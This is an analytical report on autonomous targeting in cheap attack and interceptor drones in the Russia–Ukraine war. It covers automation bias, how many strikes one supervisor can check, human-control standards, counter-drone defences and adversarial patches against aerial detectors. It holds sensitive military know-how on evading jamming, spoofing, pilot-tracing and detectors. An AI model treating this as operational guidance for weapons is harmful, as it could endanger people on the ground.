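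People check a computer's advice when they distrust it, and better software may weaken that distrust. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a 2012 experiment with a military target-selection task, participants had 50 trials in which the computer's advice was always right, then 200 in which it was right 80 percent of the time. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right in 210 of the 250 trials. If the advice had been right 99 percent of the time, the same person could expect only two or three errors, so checking would seem like wasted effort almost every time. The study also found that people differ in how easily they are misled, and linked the difference to a gene.

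Supervisors may also start making the software's mistakes themselves. In the last of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. The task was not military, but the result is relevant to training, because a pilot who has spent months with a detector that confuses vans with armoured vehicles may be a worse judge of its suggestions than a newcomer.

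### How slowly people take over

A supervisor who has only been watching needs time to understand the situation before acting. The best-known measurements come from automated cars. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported an experiment in which 26 people in a driving simulator took back control at motorway speed when the car asked them to. Doing so took them from about 2 seconds to about 26 seconds.

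The drivers were not in an emergency and could take as long as they liked, so people would probably react faster to an urgent warning. Stopping a strike may also take only one button press, whereas a driver has to start steering. But the car alerted the drivers when they needed to take over. A drone whose software has locked on to the wrong vehicle usually gives no warning, so the supervisor has to notice the error first. With about 20 seconds between lock-on and impact, a slow supervisor could easily be too late.

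A pilot who is ready to intervene can take back control very late. Chivers watched a test of the Underdog, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot marked a moving car, took his hands off the controller and let the drone dive. Twice he took back control at the last moment and steered the drone clear of the car. But he knew he would have to do this, and he was watching one drone in daylight, with no jamming and only one vehicle to follow. Most pilots expect a correct strike, so they have much less reason to stay ready to intervene.

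### How many attacks one person can check

Suppose 20 seconds pass between the software choosing a target and the drone hitting it, and a proper check takes 8 seconds. One person can then check two simultaneous attacks. The second check ends after 16 seconds, which leaves time for a stop command even if the link has a three-second delay. A third check would end after 24 seconds, when the drone has already hit. In general, one person can complete *T*/*c* checks, rounded down, where *T* is the time available and *c* is the time each check takes.

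A supervisor with 20 seconds to review ten simultaneous attacks can give each one 2 seconds, a quarter of the time a proper check needs. The supervisor could instead check two attacks properly and ignore the other eight. If one of the ten targets is a mistake and nothing indicates which one, the supervisor would then have only a 20 percent chance of checking it.

Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that lets a group of drones divide up a task. In *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, a Ukrainian officer said that he usually uses the software with three drones and that other units have used it with up to eight. The company had tested it with 25, according to the same report. The table shows what one supervisor could do if each drone in such a group attacked a different target at the same moment.

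| Simultaneous attacks | Seconds per target | Chance that one supervisor fully checks the mistaken target | People needed to check every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, Swarmer's usual group | 6.7 | 67% | 2 |
| 8, largest group reported in use | 2.5 | 25% | 4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 20% | 5 |
| 25, largest group tested | 0.8 | 8% | 13 |

The 20 and 8 seconds are assumptions, and two other assumptions in the table favour the supervisor. The first is that switching between video feeds takes no time. If each switch takes 3 seconds, a full check takes 11 seconds and one person can finish only one in 20 seconds. The second is that a full check always catches the mistake, which the evidence on automation bias makes doubtful.

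The officer said that Swarmer's software lets three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) do work that would otherwise need nine. That matters to an army short of pilots, but the six people no longer needed could also have checked targets. The remaining three could together check six simultaneous attacks if they stopped all their other work.

### When one person can safely run several drones

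One person can run many drones without overload if the drones do not all need a decision at once. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, assigns up to five heavy drones to one pilot. Software flies each drone to and from its target, which can take more than 25 minutes each way. The pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike, then moves on to the next. The pilot therefore has far more time per decision than in a lock-on attack, including time to work out what the camera is showing.

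Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, also separates the flying from the attack. One pilot can send dozens of drones to a waiting area, where they hover until instructed. In the training Chivers watched, pilots planned to fly them manually from there to their targets. In a real attack by the Khartia Brigade, three Bumblebees and an ordinary FPV drone struck a howitzer in a bunker at intervals of two minutes or less, enough time for up to fifteen 8-second checks between strikes.

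An operator needs to make only one decision about the target when several drones attack the same object. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a Bloomberg report, describes a US demonstration by the software company Auterion. An operator marked five points on a tank and pressed one button, and five drones flew the last 200 metres on their own. The operator had to judge only whether this was the right tank, but a mistake would have sent all five drones at the wrong one.

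Supervision is difficult when each drone in a group finds its own target. A Ukrainian drone developer known as Walrus told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at the same time, which could greatly reduce the need for operators. But that operator would not have time to check each target. Staggering the attacks would provide the time, since one person can keep up with 25 attacks that begin 8 seconds apart. However, the sequence would last more than three minutes, and the people under attack would have time to scatter or shoot back.

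Sources disagree on how often Ukrainian crews face this case. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, says a swarm can now include up to 690 drones. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current technology as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation and finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

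Swarmer also advertises more than 100,000 combat missions. In a description reproduced by Renaissance Capital, the company says drones carrying its software flew these missions "at varying degrees of autonomy", so the figure is not a count of group attacks. The officer who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said his unit had used Swarmer's technology more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. Supervisors who face 25 decisions at once are therefore probably still rare, although Kupriienko says the company has been preparing its software for groups of ten or more FPV drones.

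### Who decides when a Swarmer group attacks

Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, but the officer's description of a typical mission makes it hard to tell when. The operator gives three drones a zone to search for an enemy position and orders them to engage once they spot it. A reconnaissance drone maps the route, and two bombers then decide between themselves which drops its bombs and when.

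If an operator looks at the trench after the drones find it and confirms the attack, a human is in the loop. If the operator gives only the first command, they approve the strike before anyone knows exactly what the drones will find. Kupriienko's summary, "You set the target and the drones do the rest", could describe either case, because a "target" can be a particular trench or a zone that may contain one.

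In later interviews collected by Kryzhanivska, he said that an operator can intervene if something goes wrong with a single drone, but not with a swarm. He concluded that developers have to design the system in advance for lost communications, navigation errors, faulty payloads and changing conditions. Testing before the flight would then replace a supervisor's judgement, and the number of combinations to test would grow with every drone that can affect the others' decisions.

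Kupriienko compares such a mission to a "kill box", an area in which a military command permits attacks under agreed limits. Ten drones might receive orders to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment inside it. He says whoever assigns the task remains responsible for making sure no civilians are there, as with a rocket launcher or other artillery.

### Meaningful human control

The most widely used standard for supervision is "meaningful human control". Its supporters generally want a person to understand what the weapon will do, decide on the use of force and be able to intervene. A crew that approves a target marked by a green square, but can't identify what the square marks, would fail this standard even though a human is in the loop.

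Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the standard is too restrictive. They say it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that a person micromanages them, and that it limits what armies can do as people move from controlling machines to commanding them. The workload example supports part of this, since nobody can micromanage 25 simultaneous attacks. But it can equally support the opposite conclusion, that if 25 attacks need separate decisions, nobody should launch them all at once with only one supervisor.

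Another objection is that the standard has no agreed meaning. On a strict reading, someone must be able to stop the weapon until impact, which would exclude ordinary artillery shells and any lock-on drone that has lost its link. On a loose reading, one press of a button is enough. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group has moved to different wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

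Outsiders also have trouble checking whether an army meets the standard. Russia and Ukraine both say that a commander chooses among the options their targeting software presents. Miron said it was impossible to find out how far that is true. Outsiders could see from a log that someone pressed "approve" 2 seconds after a target appeared, but only if the army released it, and the log would not show what the person had understood.

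### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, "meaningful human command", modelled on the way officers direct soldiers. In mission command, which NATO and many Western armies say they follow, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the result to achieve and the risk to accept. Subordinates then decide how to carry it out. The commander sets rules and constraints and monitors progress, but does not approve each action.

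For armed drones, this would place the main human decision in the planning stage. People would choose the area, the period, the classes of target and the conditions for calling off the mission, and software would choose within those limits. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports a small example, a Swedish drone that selected its own target but relied on a map a person had drawn.

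Unlike someone watching the last 20 seconds of a flight, planners have time to study maps, compare reports, consult a lawyer and refuse an attack before a drone begins its dive. Limits on where and when drones may attack also keep working if the communication link fails, as long as the drone's navigation works. Chin and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this kind of control, arguing that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A commander might be unable to stop a particular drone but still control where and when drones attack. However, their definition of control also requires people to achieve their goals reliably. A commander who uses a detector with an unknown error rate does not meet that requirement, even if staff set those limits carefully.

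The comparison with soldiers is the weakest part of the proposal. Under the Australian military doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. A soldier with orders to destroy tanks can see a crew climbing out with their hands up and understand that the commander would not want them killed, whereas an object detector can only assign objects to the classes on its list. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this, answering "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of the principles.

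People could also use the idea of meaningful human command to justify almost any use of a weapon, because every weapon has had a commander at some point. Someone chose the area for the test in which the ten Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly attacked whatever they found. If choosing an area is enough, that test was under meaningful human command. The standard therefore needs limits tight enough for the commander to predict who could be harmed.

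Kupriienko's comparison with artillery has the same problem. A rocket lands within a minute or two of the order to fire, but a drone may search for much longer, and the person who assigned the task has to be right about civilians for that whole time. Suppose a search area starts out empty and one civilian enters per hour on average, at random times. The chance that at least one civilian enters during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*), which is about 3 percent for two minutes, 15 percent for ten minutes and 63 percent for an hour. A smaller area would lower the chance further. A short time limit can therefore protect people even without a communications link to the drone, but a commander who doesn't know how often civilians pass through has no sound basis for choosing the limit.

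## How autonomy changes defence against drones

A cheap drone's weakest point is its radio link, which defenders can detect, jam and trace back to the pilot. The pilot also needs that link to call off a strike, so a drone that flies without one and picks its own target is harder for defenders to stop and for its own side to supervise.

A defence has to detect and identify a drone, then disrupt or destroy it. The table compares what the main defences can do against the two kinds of drone.

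| Defence | Piloted drone with a radio link | Drone that neither sends nor needs radio signals |
|---|---|---|
| Radio detector | Picks up the drone's signals | Picks up nothing |
| Radar, microphones and cameras | Work within their range | Work within their range |
| Jamming the link | Often makes the drone miss | Has no effect |
| False satellite signals | Mislead a drone that navigates by satellite | Have no effect if it navigates by camera |
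| Tracing the pilot by radio | Works while the pilot transmits | Finds nothing |
| Guns, nets and interceptor drones | Work if they reach the drone | Work, but often with less warning |

### Warning and identification

A radio detector searches for the video that a drone sends to its pilot. If the video is analogue and unencrypted, a suitable receiver can also display it, so people on the ground may see that the drone is heading for them. The silent drones over Zaporizhzhia gave no such warning. Serhii Beskrestnov, the ministry adviser who warned about them in July 2026, said the army was quietly working out countermeasures, according to DSnews.

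Radio detectors can miss piloted drones too. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video*, reports Beskrestnov's warning that Ukraine's analogue detectors will stop picking up these drones once Russia completes the switch. New receivers could detect them because they still transmit, but no receiver can detect a drone that sends no signal.

Other sensors don't depend on the drone's radio signals. According to www1.ru (2026), the developers of Shadow, a Russian drone detector, recommend small radars, microphones, cameras and thermal imagers as well as radio scanners. They sell detectors, but the list is uncontroversial. Each sensor has limits. A small plastic drone returns a weak radar echo that can get lost among echoes from trees and buildings. Cameras need a clear view. Microphones pick up the motors only at short range, and less well in wind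 or near traffic.

These limits reduce the warning time. A drone flying at 25 metres per second arrives 2 minutes after a sensor detects it at 3 km, but only 20 seconds after detection at 500 metres. dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence in FPV drones will make traditional electronic warfare useless* reports that the Ukrainian military now wants developers to focus on detecting enemy drones as early as launch.

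Defenders also have to work out whose drone they have found. Russia and Ukraine launch thousands of drones at each other every day, according to *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne. A radio signal can help distinguish one type from another. Without it, defenders have to rely on the drone's shape, its course and what nearby units say they have launched, so they are more likely to shoot down their own drones or let an enemy one pass.

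### Jamming and false satellite signals

Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps said in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that its jamming suppressed up to 95 percent of enemy drones. It published the figure on a day that honours jamming specialists and didn't explain how it counted, so 95 percent is probably a best case. Even so, the figure shows how much a defence can depend on jamming. If jamming stops 95 of every 100 radio-controlled drones, 5 get past it. If 20 of the 100 need no radio link, those 20 and 4 of the others get past the jamming, for a total of 24, almost five times as many. Guns and technical faults may still stop some of them.

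A drone with lock-on guidance may no longer need its pilot by the time a short-range jammer can reach it, so it could escape the jamming without choosing its own target.

Jamming is still useful against drones that need a radio link for part of the flight, including those with lock-on guidance until the pilot has marked a target. Autonomy Global's *The Reports of My Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated*, an opinion piece from the counter-drone industry, argues that radio-based defences still matter. The industry has an interest in saying so, but most attack drones in Ukraine still have pilots, many of whom use radio. For now, jamming forces attackers to pay for fibre-optic cable or onboard software.

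Unlike jamming, spoofing sends false satellite signals to a drone. In RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones*, the analyst Thomas Withington explains that these signals often carry wrong timing information. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals, so wrong times give it a wrong position. This can send a Shahed off course even though nobody is steering it. ArmyInform's *Dual use of electronic warfare* (2025) describes Ukraine disrupting drones' navigation to protect both cities and frontline positions.

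Visual navigation avoids spoofing because it uses no satellite signal. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, said in Ukrinform's *Ukraine actively developing anti-drone tech* that Russia had started to use optical guidance, which made Ukraine's jamming less effective. Ukrainian firms are using it too. The drone maker Perun claims in razomua.media's *Drone That Cannot Be Jammed* that its drone detects false signals and switches to optical navigation with an error of up to 5 percent. If that means 5 percent of the distance flown, the drone could be a kilometre off after 20 km. It might still reach a large target such as an oil depot, but to hit a single vehicle it would need a person or an object detector to find the vehicle at the end of the flight.

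High-power electromagnetic weapons could work against a drone without a radio link, because they disrupt or damage the electronics on board. *Soft Kill* (2026), from the Norwegian air-defence blog Norsk Luftvern, gives three reasons to buy defences that fire no projectiles: effectiveness against autonomous threats, lower running costs and less collateral damage. However, an electromagnetic weapon can also affect other electronics in its beam, and a drone it disables still falls with its explosives.

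### Finding the pilot

An army that shoots down one drone still faces the crew's next one, so finding the pilot can be more useful than stopping a single attack. Two radio receivers in different places can each measure the direction of a pilot's transmissions, and the pilot is near the point where lines drawn in those directions cross. This doesn't work when the pilot controls the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no such signal.

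After launching a self-targeting drone, the crew doesn't have to transmit anything that defenders could trace. The crew can also leave before the drone arrives, while a pilot has to stay at the controls until impact. Defenders can still look for the launch or for vehicles that supply the crew, but they need an aircraft or an observer in the right place. Drone crews have a strong reason to want autonomy because it makes their work much less dangerous.

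### Guns, nets and barriers

A bullet or a net can stop a drone regardless of how it navigates. *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a 2024 RUSI report by Watling and Bronk, recommended several layers of defence. Every platoon would be able to detect and jam drones, companies would have sensors that don't transmit, existing gun mounts would be adapted to fire at drones, and battalions would have anti-aircraft guns and interceptor drones. Radio-silent drones make the jammers less useful, so defenders have to rely more on the guns and interceptors.

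Ukraine also hangs nets over roads. A photograph in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) shows a piloted Russian drone caught in one in Druzhkivka. A pilot may see a net and look for a gap, whereas software trained only to recognise vehicles may fly straight into it. But nets and walls can't cover a whole city, and a drone that hits one can still explode. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall before it reached its target.

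### Darkness, decoys and altered appearance

A drone that finds its own target has to see it, so darkness, smoke and dust can protect the target as well as endanger bystanders. These conditions badly reduced detection in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's simulations. Human pilots also need to see, but they can combine a poor picture with other information, such as a report that a vehicle has just driven into a particular barn, while a detector usually has only the image.

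Defenders have long used decoys and camouflage to fool people. Both can also fool software, though the errors may differ. A pilot may notice that a decoy tank has left no tracks and hasn't moved for a week, while a detector may mark it as a tank because its outline matches the training images. The detector could also miss a real tank under an unfamiliar cover, even though a person would easily recognise it.

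Drones running the same model will usually make the same mistake when they view a decoy from the same angle, whereas human pilots may disagree about what they see. A decoy that fools one drone could therefore fool a whole group until developers retrain the model.

### Research on fooling aerial detectors

Researchers have designed patterns, called adversarial patches, that make a detector miss an object a person can plainly see. In most published tests, researchers digitally paste the pattern into existing images. Fooling a detector with a printed patch filmed from the air is much harder, because ink changes the colours, distance blurs the details and light varies.

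Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared tests on edited images with tests on real cars. The arrangement of patterns that worked best in edited images cut the detector's score for the presence of a car by 85.5 percent on average. When they filmed real cars with printed patterns in a side street, the same arrangement cut the score by 57 percent in one test and 25 percent in another. A second arrangement, weaker in the edited images, cut it by 66 to 80 percent in the street and by 25 to 79 percent in a car park. The digital results therefore didn't predict which arrangement would work best. The physical trial used one detector and three cars.

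In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found no effect in their physical trial of the decals. But the trial was too weak to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate their simulation had predicted, since the true rate could be as high as 13.3 percent. They also compared each designed pattern with a control of the same size and found that much of the apparent effect on object detectors came from putting any object on the vehicle. Against four detectors, the designed patterns added at most 2.6 percentage points. Earlier trials they review had mixed results. In one, patterns on and near cars still worked when filmed from above, while another indicated that the real threat might be lower than earlier work had suggested.

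Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, reported the most successful physical result. Their printed pattern worked nearly as well as its digital version against a detector with no special protection. They then retrained the detector with random patches placed on the cars and with the backgrounds blacked out, which largely restored detection even though they had fewer than 1,000 training images.

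None of these experiments involved a weapon. They tested detectors on ordinary cars, and Woo and Lee assumed that whoever designed the pattern knew everything about the model. An attack drone also takes many pictures of its target from changing distances, so a pattern that works in some frames may fail in others. The results show that printed patterns can fool aerial detectors, but they give a commander little reason to rely on such a pattern for protection.

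### What captured software reveals

Defenders can learn more about a model by capturing a drone with readable files, as Ukraine did with the Molniya. A list of target classes shows which sites need warnings or barriers, and stored pictures of the ground can show where the drone was meant to go. With a working copy of the model, defenders could also test how it responds to smoke, decoys or camouflage. This would bring them much closer to the complete knowledge that Woo and Lee assumed.

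A captured piloted drone reveals less than an autonomous one, because its pilot identifies targets remotely. An army that puts its target recognition software into thousands of expendable drones has to expect the enemy to recover some copies. Encryption would make the copies harder to read, and each update makes an old copy less useful to the enemy.

If Russia encrypts the files on the next Molniya, the drone will be harder for Ukraine to defend against. Encryption would also make it harder for anyone to establish whether software or a person chose what the drone hit.

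### A fooled drone can hit something else

If camouflage hides a target from an autonomous drone, the drone may attack something else. Suppose its software attacks whichever object has the highest score above 0.4, and it scores a military truck at 0.8, a delivery van at 0.6 and a bus at 0.5. If camouflage lowers the truck's score to 0.3, the drone attacks the van instead and kills its driver.

With a threshold of 0.7, the drone would attack nothing in that scene. Its designers could program it to then keep searching, dive at a preset point, or fly somewhere empty and destroy itself. Only the last option protects bystanders reliably, and it requires the drone to be able to determine its position and have enough battery left.

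Decoys carry a similar risk. A successful decoy makes the enemy waste a drone, but the drone still explodes, which endangers residents if the decoy is beside an apartment building instead of in an empty field. False satellite signals can also move the danger, because a Shahed diverted from a power station comes down somewhere else with its warhead.

Defenders who fool a self-targeting drone need to consider what else it could attack nearby, because it keeps flying until its software finds something else that qualifies as a target or its battery runs out. A pilot who still has a link and realises that the target is a decoy can turn away or steer towards open ground. The danger to bystanders isn't new, since a jammed piloted drone can also crash into them.

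### The LITAVR and automated interception

As jamming becomes less reliable, defenders need more ways to destroy drones physically, and Ukraine increasingly uses interceptor drones to do it. Interceptors shot down AI-equipped Molniyas for the first time in late June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026). Russia typically launched up to ten of them at various times of day. The article reads like publicity for the interceptors' maker, General Cherry, and gives no figure for how many Molniyas got through, though it describes them as hard to detect.

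The LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, is one of the better-documented interceptors. Its software highlights a target at up to 2 km, depending on the weather. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and the interceptor then steers itself. The guidance works much as it does on an FPV drone, but the operator can still control the interceptor's thrust and detonate it to end the attack after the lock, at least while the link works. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* gives the LITAVR's top speed as 300 km/h, its warhead as 500 grams and its price as 83,000 hryvnias, about $1,850.

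The time available for this depends on the direction of approach. If a Shahed flies at 180 km/h and the LITAVR starts 2 km behind it at full speed, the LITAVR catches it in about 60 seconds. If they fly towards each other from the same distance, they meet after 15 seconds.

The main reason to automate interceptors is the number of drones they have to stop. Ukraine's interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, or over 110 a day, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in a year and that more than 60 percent of their missions succeed. At a 60 percent success rate, a Shahed has a 40 percent chance of getting past one interceptor and a 6.4 percent chance of getting past three, if their failures are independent. Fog could make all three fail together. Three interceptors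 would cost about $5,500 at the LITAVR's price, far less than a $35,000 Shahed. But sending three against each Shahed in a raid of 100 would take 300 sorties, and a great many pilots if each interceptor needs its own.

Several projects aim to reduce that workload. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* reports that Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology programme, wants one person to oversee several interceptors and each interceptor to destroy a Shahed reliably. In *Next-generation interceptors*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a system that automates 95 percent of an interception and has been tested in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator picks a target and orders the attack, and the system then finds, tracks and hits the target. The percentage is a poor measure of how much control people have lost, because the remaining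 5 percent includes the decision to use force.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose account of the ten self-targeting quadcopters remains unconfirmed, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. Small Wars Journal reports that "for now" the battery needs humans only at the last step, but doesn't specify whether a person would approve each interception or all 64 together. If each interception needed an 8-second check during a 60-second chase, one person could check seven, so 64 simultaneous chases would need ten people. If the targets approached head-on and left only 15 seconds, each person could make only one check, so 64 people would be needed.

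Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. The pressure to decide quickly is probably strongest in air defence, where a late decision lets a warhead through.

### Is attacking a drone different from attacking a person?

Many people who object to software choosing human targets would accept it targeting a Shahed drone, because nobody is on board to surrender or be wounded. Some rules reflect this difference. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes that the EU committed in 2021 not to fund lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over engagement decisions "against humans".

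Recognition can also be easier in the air. In the earlier base-rate example, where 1 object in 100 was a target, only 31 percent of the objects the detector flagged were targets. If half of the objects in the sky during a night raid are Shaheds, that figure rises to 98 percent for the same detector. Ukraine has had no civilian air traffic since 2022, which raises the share of targets. Near a working airport the share would be far lower, and acting on one false alarm could kill everyone on a passenger plane.

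The distinction between attacking drones and attacking people is harder to keep in practice. DroneXL (2026) describes a ground test of similar AI targeting by SkyFall, another Ukrainian interceptor maker. Staff walked through a clearing posing as Russian soldiers while a drone's targeting system located one of them and waited for the pilot's order. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Defence Forces arsenal expands*, says that the Alexa Spatium, a jet-powered interceptor, can attack drones, ground and surface targets, and "rotary-wing aircraft", a category that includes crewed helicopters. Because the same aircraft can attack both drones and people, a rule that allows autonomy only against uncrewed targets would have to cover the software's target list and the way a unit uses the aircraft.

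### Falling debris

Shooting down a drone can kill people even if the software identifies it correctly. Ignoring air resistance, the wreck of a Shahed hit at a height of 2,000 metres while flying at 180 km/h takes about 20 seconds to fall and could land a kilometre further on. Its warhead may still explode. Interceptors that miss also fall with explosives on board, although an operator who can detonate one in the air, as with the LITAVR, has some control over where it comes down.

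Capturing a drone whole avoids some of this. Scientific American's *Drone-on-Drone Combat in Ukraine Marks a New Era of Aerial Warfare* describes the DroneHunter, a radar-guided autonomous interceptor that catches small drones in flight. Its maker, Fortem Technologies, says it can also catch Shaheds.

Waiting to shoot until a Shahed is over open country is safer for people on the ground only if defenders still have time to hit it before it reaches a town. If it is already over houses, defenders have to compare the danger from falling wreckage with the danger at its probable target. An object detector that recognises Shaheds cannot make this comparison, which depends on where people are below and what the Shahed is likely to hit. Engineers could give the system a map of places where it must not intercept, but someone would still have to decide how many Shaheds to let through to protect people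 there from wreckage.

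## Why autonomy is spreading through cheap drones

Armies keep moving steps of an attack from pilots to software, even though the software makes mistakes that a pilot would often catch. They do this because radio links break, the enemy hunts pilots, factories make drones faster than armies can train crews, and neither side wants the other to automate first. The computers needed are now cheap enough to throw away with the drone.

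### Broken links and distant targets

Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. Brave1 was already planning for a front line where pilots would have no connection to their drones. Jamming also reaches far behind the front. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes soldiers running an electronic warfare system outside Kyiv.

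A lost link matters most when the target is moving and far away. A drone flying at 120 km/h takes 50 minutes to travel 100 km. A truck at 50 km/h covers about 42 km in that time, so coordinates from before the launch no longer show where it is. A pilot with a satellite link could find the truck again, but Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network earlier in 2026, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). In a Ukrainian investigation (2026), Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that Russia wants drones that search an area by themselves so that it can attack distant moving targets.

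Russia has also improved the link between drones and their pilots. Its drones increasingly use mesh networks, in which each drone relays signals for the others, and a pilot can stay in control while the mesh works. Jamming therefore creates pressure to improve the link as well as to build drones that can operate without one.

### Scarce pilots and plentiful drones

Euromaidan Press reported in 2026 that Rubicon, a Russian drone centre, has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. Drones that need less piloting let crews launch from further away and let an army use less skilled people. Both are strong reasons for Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, to use such drones.

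Russia is also training more people. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) finds that private drone schools spread new equipment faster than the army's own courses, and that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030. Although that figure includes civilian work, it doesn't suggest that the government expects software to replace its pilots soon.

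Production adds to the strain on crews. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine's 2025 output of 4.5 million FPV drones comes to about 12,300 a day. If each crew could fly ten a day, Ukraine would need more than 1,200 crews working every day to use them all.

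Large numbers also make errors easier for the attacker to accept. Molfar and AIN argue that the quantity of drones would make up for even a 25 percent error rate. At that rate, an army that launches 1,000 drones still gets 750 correct strikes. The other 250 drones may hit something else, so launching more drones increases the danger to people on the ground.

### Fear of being second

Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that Ukraine has to make decisions faster than its enemy and that AI is "about our survival" (NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that the first side to master autonomous warfare may gain a decisive advantage.

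This fear can drive a race even if neither side's drones work well, because each government has to judge the other's progress from wreckage and boasts. The first side to field a new type of drone may not win outright. Russia fielded fibre-optic drones first and gained from it, especially in the Kursk region, but Ukraine copied them and the war went on. Still, a defence minister can't count on having time to catch up again.

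### What low cost changes

Matching camera images to stored pictures once took heavy equipment. The unit that does this in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg and has a 25 MHz processor, according to Molfar and AIN. They say a Raspberry Pi 4 is now enough. That computer is the size of a credit card, and its processor's clock speed is at least 60 times higher. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, says such a computer costs about $100.

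Recognising and choosing targets takes more computing power. The Nvidia Jetson Orin module in Russia's V2U drone sells for $249 and is meant for developers and students, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. Complete guidance modules are cheap too. The cheapest version of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 costs $150, according to The Strategist, above the $50 to $100 reported earlier.

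A $249 computer adds 50 percent to the cost of a $500 FPV drone but only 0.7 percent to that of a $35,000 Shahed. If 15 percent of pilots' FPV drones hit their targets, the computer has to raise that rate to about 22.5 percent to pay for itself. On a Shahed, almost any improvement would justify the expense. Several sources told Euromaidan Press that expensive computer boards make no sense on expendable drones, and some pilots would rather buy another drone than an upgrade.

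The price of computing power will probably keep falling. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a successor to its entry-level module with twice the performance, due in the first half of 2027. The company lists home robots and delivery drones as uses. A weapon with the new module could examine twice as many image tiles in the same time, which would ease one of the main limits on small onboard detectors.

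### Removing the pilot by software update

If a drone's software marks possible targets for the pilot to choose from, an update could make the software select the highest-scoring one itself. An inspector who counted airframes or examined their hardware would miss the change. CSIS describes Russian developers giving existing drones new roles through software updates and minimal changes to the airframe.

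Most FPV drones still lack technology they would need for full autonomy, although Molfar and AIN say that the last step no longer depends on technology. A drone whose module only follows a marked patch of image relies on a pilot to fly it to the area and find the target, so it would also need navigation and recognition. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching terrain, told Euromaidan Press that the neural network was one piece, with "35 other things that need to work well". Full autonomy would be a much smaller update for a Molniya that already carries visual navigation and an object detector.

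Software settings can also determine what a drone does when its operator loses contact during the flight. Serhii Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that when some Russian drones are jammed, their standard program has them keep searching for a target until they run out of fuel. Another program makes the drone strike anywhere (vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report, December 2026). Developers could write a third that sends the drone to an empty field.

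### How consumer computers reach weapons

Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in 2022. The module that Ukrainian military intelligence says it found in the S-71M cruise missile went on sale a year later, so Russia must have obtained it indirectly. Nvidia said that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels". It said it can't track products after selling them but will act if it finds a customer violating US export controls (OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*).

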